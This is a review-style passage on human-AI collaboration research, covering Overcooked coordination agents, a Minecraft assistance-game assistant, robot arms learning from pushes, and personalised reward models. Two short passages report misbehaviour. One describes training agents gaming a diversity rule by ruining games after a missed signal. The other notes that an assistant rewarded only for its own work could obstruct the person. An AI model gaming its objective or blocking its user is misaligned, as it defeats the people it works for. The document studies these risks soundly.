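The team trained some agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. To train another agent, they first recorded pairs of people playing 12 to 17 games in each kitchen. A neural network learned from half of these recordings to predict what a person would do in each situation, a technique called *behaviour cloning*. The team then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to score well with this imitation as its partner. A second imitation, trained on the other half of the recordings, served as the test partner.

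The self-play agents scored very well with themselves but much worse with the test partner. The agent trained with an imitation of people did considerably better with that partner. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The pattern was the same but weaker, with the agent trained with the imitation beating the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly equalling the best of them in the other two.

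The overall advantage over plain self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the team removed 41 games, many of them because the player mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those uncooperative games included, the advantage was just short of significance (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was in the way, and players learned to keep clear. The imitation model does not adapt, so it makes a rigid agent look worse than it would be with a person.

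A small error in the human model could also make performance much worse. In two kitchens, the team tested a planner that computes its best moves from a prediction of what its partner will do. It did well when the prediction was exactly right. When the planner used one imitation of human play to predict its partner but was paired with the other, the two often got stuck in a loop until the end of the game, although both imitations came from the same pool of players. This happened partly because, in this set-up, neither player ever acted at random.

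Agents trained by self-play can coordinate poorly with other partners because each settles on a *convention*, an arbitrary but consistent way of dividing the work, such as always going clockwise. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained ten self-play agents in the same way from different random starting points. In Coordination Ring, an agent scored 287 on average with a copy of itself and 41 with one of the others. In Forced Coordination, the scores were 200 and 10.

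### Training with many artificial partners

One remedy is to train the agent with many different partners. *Fictitious co-play*, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this without recordings of people. It first trains several pairs of agents by self-play, and also keeps earlier, less skilled versions of each. It then trains a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool. The new agent isn't told which partner it has, so it must adapt to how that partner behaves.

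The pool is useful only if its members cooperate in different ways. Two agents can take different routes to the same pot and still work together perfectly, so comparing their movements can overstate how varied they are. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead add a convention to the pool if it scores well when both players follow it and badly when paired with the conventions already there.

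Agents can exploit this rule. An agent might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game, then cooperate if its partner picks the plate up and ruin the game if not. It then scores low with other agents even if they would cook in much the same way. Sarkar and colleagues prevented this by also training each agent on games that start with a mixture of partners and switch to self-play at a random moment. An agent that ruins the game after a missed signal then also lowers its self-play score.

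The result was tested with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, the average score was 3.68, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 when people played with an expert human.

People's conventions varied in the same experiment. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match situations from these games to the eight conventions in the pool. Twenty of the 25 players most often followed the convention that self-play had found first, three mostly followed a second convention, and two mostly followed a third. Nobody followed a single convention throughout. A model of the typical player would therefore be right about most people most of the time, but it would sometimes be wrong about each player.

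### The player who wants tomato soup

The partners in such a pool may follow different conventions, but they all try to get the highest score, and people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a kitchen called Distant Tomato. Customers order onion soup and tomato soup, but the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns points faster. Every agent in the fictitious co-play pool learned to cook only onion soup. If a player who dislikes onions puts tomatoes in a pot, an agent trained with this pool adds onions to it, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

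Yu and colleagues' method, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives each artificial partner a reward function of its own:

partner's reward = w₁ × (first event) + w₂ × (second event) + …

The events include picking up an onion and delivering a soup, and the program draws the weights w at random. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes learns to handle tomatoes, regardless of the effect on the score. The program discards partners that behave too much like others in the pool. Of the 36 partners in the final pool, half have hidden rewards and half are ordinary partners that pursue the game score. The assistant then trains with all of them without seeing their weights.

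With a scripted player who put only tomatoes in the pot, this assistant scored 278, while agents from three other methods scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens. In Distant Tomato, only the new assistant correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, which it did 1.4 times per game. Despite this flexibility, it did about as well as the others with players who preferred onions, scoring 340 while they scored between 325 and 344. In a kitchen with three pots and several kinds of order, it scored 383 with people, while the others scored at most 324. In Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, the methods did about equally well.

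Tests with imitations of human players showed little of these gains. When Yu and colleagues used imitations from 2019 as partners, the new assistant did slightly better than the best alternative in one kitchen and equally well in two. They found that the imitations covered only a narrow range of human behavior. Those three kitchens also have no tomatoes, which limits the unusual preferences a player can have.

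During training, the assistant's partners had hidden rewards, but its own reward was always the game score, so it wasn't trained to give people what they want. It helps with tomato soup because a finished soup earns points and a spoiled one doesn't. If a player just enjoyed lining up plates on the counter, the assistant would learn to work around them rather than bring more plates.

This aim also lets the method avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Yu and colleagues proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward function can account for it. A high weight on tomatoes could therefore reflect a taste or just a habit, but the assistant can score equally well in either case.

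### Whether human data is necessary

Carroll and colleagues took their results as evidence for using human data, but acknowledged that training in a wide enough range of situations might provide most of the same benefit. In 2026, three teams tested agents with real people after training them without recordings of human play.

In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) trained an agent to switch between a few skills, each lasting several moves. During training, the agent earned extra reward when a skill produced similar situations with different partners and was easy to tell apart from the other skills.

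Kang and colleagues made their artificial partners avoid particular states, such as standing in a certain spot, which forced the partners to find other ways to do the task. The program gradually stopped blocking states that the task depends on, such as picking up a plate. In Coordination Ring, the resulting agent scored 333 when paired with a copy of itself and 316 with a separately trained version, so it had largely avoided the problem of incompatible conventions.

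Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens in Overcooked as well as the partners. They count over 700 papers on working with new partners in the game, almost none of which address new kitchens. People played with their agent in two kitchens where it had never trained, while most of the agents it was compared with had trained in those kitchens.

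| | People | Kitchens | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | 19, after excluding 6 who did not finish | 5 | Scores 30% to 75% higher than one earlier method |
| Kang and colleagues | 40, in one-minute games | 5 | Highest score in every kitchen, and fewest collisions per delivery |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73, each in one kitchen with six agents | 2 | Highest average score, and the best ratings for adapting to the player |

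These studies show that agents can keep improving at working with people without learning from recordings of them. Recordings might still help, since none of the three studies reports a comparison with an agent trained on human play. Comparing scores between papers doesn't settle the question, because differences in how carefully teams train their agents can be larger than the differences between methods. When Yu and colleagues reimplemented fictitious co-play, it scored 161 in Coordination Ring with an imitation of a human player, while the best score in the earlier literature was 93 or 107, depending on where the agent started.

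Human recordings were still useful for testing. All three teams also paired their agents with imitations of people, and each team's own method outperformed its rivals there, as it had with real people. The size of the advantage with imitations was a less reliable guide to the size with people. In Counter Circuit, Ahmad and colleagues' agent scored 27% more than its rival with an imitation and 56% more with people.

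Zhang and colleagues also looked at what their agent had learned about its partners. During training, it had to predict the next state of the kitchen, which partly depends on what the partner does. The agent predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately when the pair was scoring well. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one case, one pot needed one more onion and a nearer pot needed two more. With a skilled artificial partner, the agent put its onion in the nearer pot and left the partner to add the last one. With a beginner, it walked to the other pot and finished the soup itself.

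### Building a house the assistant cannot see

In Overcooked, both players start out knowing how to earn points. *AssistanceZero* uses Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks, to test an assistant that starts without this knowledge. The task is an assistance game in which the reward depends on the design of a house and is hidden from the assistant.

The person sees the house they have to build as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of nine materials or air. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. Some help, such as digging out the foundations once the person has marked their outline, requires little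 knowledge of the goal, but adding the right decorations requires much more.

The researchers first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, but the assistant contributed nothing. A model imitating a human player completed 71% of the house with 200 actions when working alone, and 72% with 203 actions when working with the assistant.

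The researchers think the reward was too noisy for the assistant to learn from. It depended on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about where a block should go was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

Rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself, and adding a training signal for placing the right ones, raised its contribution to 7%. The researchers point out that the first change has a serious drawback, because an assistant credited only for its own work may have a reason to stop the person from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

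### Four outputs and a search

The successful method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so it has to predict both. A neural network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

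- a policy for the assistant
- an estimate of the current situation's value
- a goal prediction, which gives the probability of each type of block at each location
- a prediction of the person's next action

The network predicts the goal by assigning a probability to each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations. This takes only 11,000 numbers, whereas assigning a probability to each of the 10^400 possible houses would be infeasible.

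Before acting, the assistant runs many simulations of how the game might continue. Each one goes as follows:

1. It picks one of its own actions, favouring those that have turned out well in earlier simulations, that the policy suggests, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the predicted probabilities and works out what the world would look like after both actions.
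3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals. If there is a 70% chance that a stone block belongs somewhere, placing one there is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that the search hasn't covered. The value output estimates what the rest of the game is worth from there, and the program updates its estimates for the actions that led to it.

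The assistant then favours the actions it tried most often. After each batch of games, the program trains the policy to match the results of the search, and the value to match the rewards that followed. It trains the two predictions on the real blueprint and the person's real actions, which are available during training but hidden from the assistant while it plays.

With the same human model as before, this assistant built 27% of the house. The pair completed 80% of it, and the human model needed 158 actions instead of 200. The assistant did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO didn't come from extra computation during the game. In a separate test, a version without memory built nothing useful, as expected when the clues to the goal are spread over the whole game.

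### Eight models of a builder

The assistant learns by playing with a human model, so the researchers had to choose one, and they compared eight. Two were trained only to maximize reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. The PPO model includes some randomness that makes it approximate the Boltzmann choice model.

Three other models use behaviour cloning to imitate recordings of five people building houses. In half of the 18 recorded sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the sessions with a helper and one from all of them. The last three models add planning to these imitations using a method called piKL, which searches ahead for actions that earn reward but favours those that are more probable under the imitation model.

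The table shows four of the eight. The prediction error is the average −log(probability) of the actions people took when playing alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
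| Imitation plus planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%, while an error of 12.23 means a probability of about one in 200,000. The reward-based models built far faster than people and hardly ever predicted what people would do. This is strong evidence against using the Boltzmann model to predict individual actions, at least when a person has thousands of actions to choose from.

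The imitation model predicted people best but built too slowly. Small errors led it into situations that weren't in the recordings, where it made more errors. Adding planning brought its pace close to that of real people and made its predictions only slightly worse. The match in pace depends partly on a setting that controls how closely the search follows the imitation model, and the researchers chose a value that gave a good balance. With a looser setting, the model built 60% of the house in five minutes, and with a stricter one it built 36%.

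They then trained an assistant with each human model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The models that combined imitation and planning generally produced the best assistants, and the two reward-based models produced the worst. This suggests that human data matters more here than in Overcooked, perhaps because the assistant has to infer the goal from the person's actions. An assistant with a wrong model of how people build will misread what they are building. However, the test partners were programs, and six of the eight had learned from the same five people.

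### From simulated builders to real ones

For the main comparison, the researchers used the model that combined planning with imitation of all the sessions. It builds better than the model in the PPO tests and, working alone, completes 90% of a house in 245 actions. They compared the new assistant with two others. One predicts what the person will do next and does it when confident, like code autocomplete. The other starts from the same predictions and then learns to imitate the expert helper in the recordings.

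| | House completed | Human actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human model alone | 90% | 245 | – |
| With the autocomplete assistant | 90% | 240 | 2% |
| With the assistant that imitates an expert | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| With the AssistanceZero assistant | 93% | 179 | 26% |

The new assistant saved 66 actions, or 27%. The assistant that imitates an expert was at a disadvantage because it had only nine sessions with a human helper to learn from. The researchers also left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, because they considered it hard to apply when raters would have to judge single actions such as a step to the left. The experiment therefore doesn't show that assistance games work better than that method.

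Sixteen people then each built the same house five times in a study. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the assistant that imitates an expert, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human, in random order. They didn't know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the human expert at 4.0 on average, the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 and the assistant that imitates an expert at 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

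Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. Nobody had programmed it to respond to corrections this way. It had learned to treat a broken block, like other evidence, as information about what the house should look like.

In this experiment, the assistant formed a new estimate of the goal house for each player, but it had trained with one pooled model of how people build. Someone who works in an unusual order, or often misplaces blocks and fixes them later, could mislead it.

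### What the games leave out

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the goal. A Minecraft player, for example, can look at the blueprint at any time, and it never changes. But someone redesigning a kitchen may not know what they want until they see it, and may change their mind halfway through. An assistant that has learned to reconstruct a fixed blueprint could treat that change of mind as a mistake.

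Players sometimes pursued their own goals. In Carroll and colleagues' study, some people blocked the agent, seemingly because they were curious about where it would fail. The researchers removed these games, which made sense for measuring teamwork but also excluded people whose preferences differed from the official goal. Yu and colleagues came closest to studying such preferences by letting volunteers play freely before asking them to aim for a high score. Players ranked the new assistant as the most helpful during free play, but the researchers couldn't check whether it had correctly inferred what each player wanted.

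Mistakes in these games also do little harm. Someone can remove a wrong block with one action, so it makes sense for an assistant to build whenever it is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The same policy would be dangerous for an assistant that sends emails or handles medication. The assistants in these studies couldn't ask questions, so the experiments don't test whether an assistant knows when to check with the person first.

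Finally, the sessions are short. Kang and colleagues' games lasted a minute, and Zhang and colleagues' participants typically spent 34 minutes on the whole experiment. A player can learn an agent's habits in that time, but not come to rely on the agent or want different things because of it.

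## Laboratory studies of robots that learn a person's preferences

A robot arm that gets a preference wrong can spill coffee on the person next to it, but that person can also correct the arm by moving it by hand. Researchers have tried to use these corrections to teach robots what a person wants. They have also tried using comparisons, button presses and what the person does in their own part of a shared task.

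### Two ways of driving

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had people compare driving styles instead of demonstrating them, because a passenger who likes brisk driving may not be able to drive that way herself. Their program shows two ways a car could drive among other moving vehicles, and the person chooses the one they prefer.

The program designs each pair of options itself, so that the person's answer should rule out as much as possible of the remaining range of weights in her reward function. Sadigh and colleagues found that, on a driving task, this method learned the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't design the pairs. They also tested it with real people. But each answer gives at most one bit of information, so identifying one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions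 takes at least ten questions, and the person has to stop what she is doing to answer them.

### A push on the arm

People usually push a robot arm because it is doing something wrong. Most arms treat the push as a disturbance. Under *impedance control*, for example, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its original path when the person lets go, so they have to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O’Malley and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that instead learns from the push and immediately replans the rest of its movement.

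The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. For each feature of the task, it then applies a simple rule:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the pushed path − feature on the planned path)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns. Suppose the feature is the mug's average height above the table, its starting weight is zero, and α is 5. If a push lowers the average height from 0.40 to 0.30 metres, the weight becomes 5 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.5. Height now counts against a path, so the robot carries the mug lower for the rest of the trip.

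Ten people with technical backgrounds tested this on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it closer to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force, pushed for less time and got the cup closer to the desired path. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on average and the other robot's at 1.7.

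However, participants didn't find the robot any easier to predict. One said that after a hard push it would sometimes "fall into another mode and then do things correctly". This is a drawback because people who correct a robot by hand need to know how it will move next.

The rule also learns from each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that this loses information, since people often need several connected pushes to fix a complex movement.

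### When no known preference explains the push

Bajcsy and colleagues' robot considered only speed and the one feature that each task was about. Suppose instead that a robot considers height but not tilt, and someone turns a tilted mug upright. Her hand will probably also lower the mug slightly, and the robot, using the rule above, will infer that she wants it lower.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by having the robot estimate beta, the rationality parameter, along with the weights. If the person's behaviour looks like a poor choice under every reward function the robot can represent, the best explanation is a low beta. Fisac and colleagues used the same idea in a drone that predicted where someone would walk.

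As in the train example, the same evidence changes the robot's beliefs less when beta is low. Suppose a demonstration scores 2 points higher if she wants to protect the laptop than if she wants to stay near the table, and the alternatives score the same either way. At beta = 1, the demonstration favours the laptop hypothesis by exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. At beta = 0.01, the ratio is only 1.02 to 1, and at zero the robot's beliefs don't change.

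This calculation is too slow to run while someone is holding the arm, so for pushes Bobu and colleagues use an approximation:

1. The robot bends its planned path to fit the push and measures how much each known feature changes.
2. It works out the smallest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount.
3. It estimates beta as k / (2λ × (actual push² − smallest push²)), where k is the number of directions a push can have and λ is how much people are assumed to dislike effort.
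4. It compares this beta with values from earlier recordings, in which the researchers knew what people were trying to correct. This gives p, the probability that the known features explain the push.
5. It changes the weights as before, but multiplies the change by p.

The table shows the calculation for two pushes on a mug, with k = 2, λ = 1 and α = 5. The values of p are made up.

| | Lowering the mug | Turning it upright |
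|---|---|---|
| Downward part of the push | 3 | 1 |
| Sideways part of the push | 0.5 | 3 |
| Smallest push with the same effect on height | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated beta | 4 | 0.11 |
| p | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Change in height (metres) | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Change in weight under the 2017 rule | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Change in weight after multiplying by p | −0.405 | −0.015 |

A person who wants the mug lower pushes almost straight down, so the robot can interpret her effort. A person who is turning the mug upright puts most of her effort into a motion that doesn't affect its height, so the robot learns almost nothing from her.

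Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who corrected either the height or the angle of a cup. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature being corrected, the new method ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed beta. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well. Participants reported that the new method learned fewer things they hadn't meant to teach. They didn't think it understood them better, as one would expect from a method that only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing.

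A robot can also fail to notice that it is missing a feature. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm from a shelf to a table while keeping a cup of coffee away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body. From one starting position, it correctly had low confidence in every explanation of the person's guidance. From another, some people's paths happened to avoid a laptop too, and the robot became confident that they were protecting the laptop. A robot that had learned this would have no reason to keep the coffee away from the person if someone then moved the laptop.

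The opposite error can happen when people don't move in the way the reward function scores highest. When the task was to keep a cup close to the table, the highest-scoring path dropped straight down and stayed just above the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually. As a result, the robot couldn't clearly tell from a single demonstration which feature mattered. It identified the right feature when it combined all 12 people's demonstrations, but a household robot may have only one person to learn from.

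Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. Someone with a tremor might push the robot inefficiently, and it would then learn too little from her even if its model already included the feature she cares about. They suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask, or could disregard the correction and carry on. Carrying on seems risky if she was pushing the robot to protect herself.

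### Who does which part

People can also have preferences about how to share work with a robot. Someone unloading a dishwasher might want to handle the glasses herself and leave the cutlery to the robot. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) models this by adding three rewards: one for finishing the task, one for the parts the robot is suited to and one for the parts the person likes doing. The robot has the first two and must infer the third.

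To infer a person's preferences from her actions, a robot needs an assumption about what she expects it to do. Zhao and colleagues assume that she chooses as if the robot will respond in the best possible way. If she reaches for a crate that takes two to lift, the robot infers that she wants to move it and expects help. They compared this method with one that assumes she is deliberately teaching the robot, and with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which in this comparison learned one combined reward.

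In simulations of a tidying task, the method designed to learn from a teacher did best with simulated people who taught, while Zhao and colleagues' method did better with the others. Five real people then did a similar task on a screen, each controlling one of two robot arms. By the third round, teams using Zhao and colleagues' method reached 72% of the best possible reward, or 86% when the robot also sought out situations in which the person's choices would be informative. Teams using maximum entropy reached 62%, and those using the method designed for a teacher reached 48%.

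This hints that people don't naturally teach robots the way some theories of assistance assume, but five people are too few to establish it, and Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests. In the dishwasher example, their model would also represent only what the person likes to do herself, not what she wants the robot to do or avoid.

### Learning from the person's own work

In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, a Yale study, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined deliberate feedback with evidence from people's ordinary actions. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person making a pizza, who can press one button to approve of the robot's action and another to disapprove. The robot also treats each of her own actions as a choice, following the Boltzmann model. It can learn from these actions because Candon and colleagues assume that the same preferences apply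 to both partners, so if she puts the cheese on before the sauce, the robot should bring the cheese first.

A robot can learn more from a person's own actions than from her complaints. Suppose four ingredients are left, and the robot is unsure whether she wants cheese next (worth 2, with the others worth 0) or has no preference. At beta = 1, if she adds cheese, the probability that she wants it rises from 0.50 to 0.74. If the robot brings sauce and she presses the disapproval button, the probability rises only to 0.55, because the press means only that one of the other three ingredients would have been better.

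| Average error in the learned weights | Buttons only | Her actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulated collaborations, ten pizzas each | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 21 real people, three pizzas each | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

In the simulations, using both signals was clearly better than using either alone. With real people, the differences between the three methods were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The share of the robot's actions that would go against the person's preferences, a more practical measure, was lowest using only the person's actions (33%), followed by both signals (36%) and buttons only (47%).

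The simulated people were much easier to learn from. They pressed the correct button after every robot action, while real people could press when they liked, and a second robot on the table sometimes reminded them to. The real participants also made fewer pizzas, so the two rows of errors aren't directly comparable. Candon and colleagues ran all the learning on recordings afterwards, so nobody in the study worked with a robot that was adapting to them.

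### Carrying something together

When a person and a robot carry an object together, the robot has to infer both where the person is going and how they like to get there. *Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) calls the first an intention and the second a preference. In the study, at Delft, a person and a robot arm moved a clothes hanger between three hooks. People could move it across, lower it and rotate it in any order.

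The robot learns a reward function that depends on the destination. During each move, it updates the probability of each destination from what the person does, and it waits when it is too unsure. It loses 1 point for a wrong action and 0.33 for needless waiting, so if it looks only one step ahead, it should act when the chance of being right is above 67%.

The study had 24 participants aged 19 to 77. Each made nine moves with this robot and nine with one that copied what the person did the last time they were in the same position and had started from the same hook. The copying robot did better on the third move, which repeated the first. On most of the others, the learning robot took more correct actions, and overall it took no more wrong ones. Participants said the learning robot made the task easier and understood their preferences better, and they trusted it more.

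The force measurements didn't show the same benefit. People generally exerted more force when the robot was more active, even when it was doing the right thing. Van der Spaa and colleagues think this is partly because the robot moved in straight lines, which people found unnatural, and because some wanted it to go faster. The robot had learned the order of the steps but not how people wanted it to move during them, a problem the questionnaire alone would not have revealed.

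On the eighth move, people turned back halfway. The robot handled this at the time, but it later learned from the whole move as if they had intended to turn back from the start, which made its model of their preferences worse.

People also differ in what they find comfortable. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Human Preferences for Physical Human-Robot Cooperation*, van der Spaa (2024) first built a robot that proposed the most ergonomic way to share a task. Van der Spaa then turned to robots that learn from people's behaviour, because people don't necessarily prefer the ergonomic option and the robot shouldn't impose it on them.

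### Personal safety margins

People also differ in how close they will let a robot come and how fast they will let it move. Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that robots should learn these limits. A cautious person may refuse to use a robot that seems reckless, while a bolder person may give up on one that is too slow.

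In their proposal, a person watches or demonstrates some movements, such as a robot tossing her an object, and labels each as safe or unsafe. A program learns a filter from the labels and applies it on top of the ordinary safety limits. Suppose the ordinary limit keeps the arm at least 20 cm away from her. If she is a beginner, her labels might raise this to 60 cm. A few months later she could relabel the same movements, and the margin might shrink to 35 cm, but it could never go below 20 cm. To save her time, the program would ask mostly about movements near the boundary, where she is most likely to have changed her mind.

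Prabhakar and Billard's position paper reports no experiment. They expect people to accept more risk as they gain experience, which seems plausible. However, someone may relax because nothing has gone wrong yet, which is weak evidence that a rare accident won't happen. A person's labels show what that person is comfortable with, so the ordinary safety limits have to be strict enough without them.

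### Small groups and short meetings

The studies with physical robots have an advantage over simulations because they involved real people, who pushed, hesitated and made mistakes in ways nobody had programmed. These studies provide less evidence about whether a robot can discover an individual's preferences.

| | Participants | Who chose the preference | Time with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajcsy and colleagues | 10, all with technical backgrounds | The researchers | Two 15-second attempts per task with each robot, after practice |
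| Bobu and colleagues (corrections) | 12, of whom 10 had technical backgrounds | The researchers | Two recorded rounds per task with each method, after practice |
| van der Spaa and colleagues | 24 | The participant, who then had to keep to it | Nine moves with each robot, in 2.5 to 4 minutes, after practice |
| Candon and colleagues | 21, of whom 16 were students | The participant, from a list | Three pizzas in a 45-minute session, after practice |

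The first two teams chose the goal, so their results show that people can communicate a given preference by pushing the robot. This is easier than teaching a robot a preference that they have never put into words. The other two teams let people choose, but only from options that the robot could already represent.

In all four studies, the researchers also chose which features the robot could consider. At home, nobody will have prepared the right list in advance. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a similar limitation in robots that learn from several kinds of feedback. These robots need either prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best path, and both are impractical when someone is physically guiding the robot.

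Small samples are less of a problem for comparing two robots, because each participant tried both, and the gains in Bajcsy and colleagues' study were large. But they make it much harder to find the people a method fails. If a method went badly wrong for one person in 20, a study with 12 participants would have a 54% chance of including no such person. The sessions were also too short to show whether preferences change as people get used to a robot, which Prabhakar and Billard's proposal depends on.

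The four teams measured effort, errors in the learned preferences and participants' opinions. None reported near misses or other measures of physical danger. In the three studies where people handled the arm, their protection came largely from a controller that let them push it aside, whatever the robot had learned. Someone working with a robot too heavy or fast to push aside would not have that protection, and these experiments don't show that a learned model of the person could replace it.

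## How well personal reward models predict recorded choices

Unlike the robot studies, collections of recorded choices can cover hundreds or thousands of people. In many of these collections, each person compared pairs of chatbot answers. To test a personal reward model, researchers hide some of each person's choices, fit the model to the rest and count how often it predicts the hidden ones. Random guessing would be right half the time. A pooled reward model is harder to beat because people agree about many answers, and a model can predict those choices without using any information about the individual.

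### From a crowd to one person

Few people will ever supply enough choices to train a neural network. Many methods therefore learn a list of features from everybody's choices and then estimate only how much each person cares about each feature:

r_u(x) = w_u · φ(x)

Here φ(x) lists the features of answer x and w_u lists the weights of person u. The reward r_u(x) is the sum of each feature times its weight.

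Suppose an accountant and a first-time buyer both ask a chatbot how mortgages work, and it can give either of two answers.

| | Detailed answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Plainness of language | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Reward for the accountant (weights 2 and 1) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Reward for the first-time buyer (weights 1 and 3) | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Reward with average weights (1.5 and 2) | 1.75 | 2.05 |

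The features are the same for both people, but the accountant ranks the detailed answer first and the buyer ranks it second. A model with their average weights would give both of them the plain answer.

To adapt the model to a new person, a program keeps φ fixed and fits only her weights, using the same loss as for any other comparison. Each choice she makes narrows the range of likely weights a little. The detailed mortgage answer scores 0.6 higher on detail and 0.6 lower on plainness than the other answer, so if she picks it, she probably gives detail more weight than plainness. In real systems, φ comes from a language model, and the features have no names.

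Restrictions on the weights limit which tastes a model can represent. Low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), a method from 2025, doesn't allow negative weights and makes each person's weights add up to one. With a single feature, everyone's weight is therefore one, and LoRe ranks answers the same way for everyone. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, so one person can like what another dislikes. On artificial data with one feature, its model predicted 89% of hidden choices correctly, while LoRe predicted 51%.

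### Latent variables, summaries and fast weights

A weighted sum may be too simple for some tastes. In 2024, Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning, which describes each person with a *latent variable* z, a short list of numbers that nobody observes directly. One network, the encoder, reads some of her comparisons and produces a bell curve for z, with a best guess and a degree of uncertainty. The reward model then takes z as an extra input, so its scores can depend on z in complicated ways. Training maximises

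(average log-probability of her choices, given z) − KL(her bell curve, a standard bell curve)

The first term favours accurate predictions. The second, a KL divergence, keeps her bell curve close to the standard one unless her choices justify moving it. For a new user, the encoder computes z from a few comparisons without further training.

A system can also describe a person in words. A language model summarizes her history, for example as "prefers short answers with worked examples", and the reward model takes this summary as input along with each new answer. She can check and correct the summary far more easily than a list of numbers.

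It may be simpler to put a user's past comparisons directly into the reward model's prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested such models by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history. In cases where the swap should have reversed the prediction, the models gave the same prediction 86% of the time. They were still using the history in some way, since adding it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on other cues, such as which questions the user had asked before. Telling one of the models to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

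Their alternative is *test-time training*, which adjusts a small part of the network, its "fast weights", to each user's comparisons just before it scores a new answer. In the simplified version that they analyse, the adjustment changes the new answer's score in proportion to

sum over past comparisons of (similarity to the chosen answer − similarity to the rejected answer)

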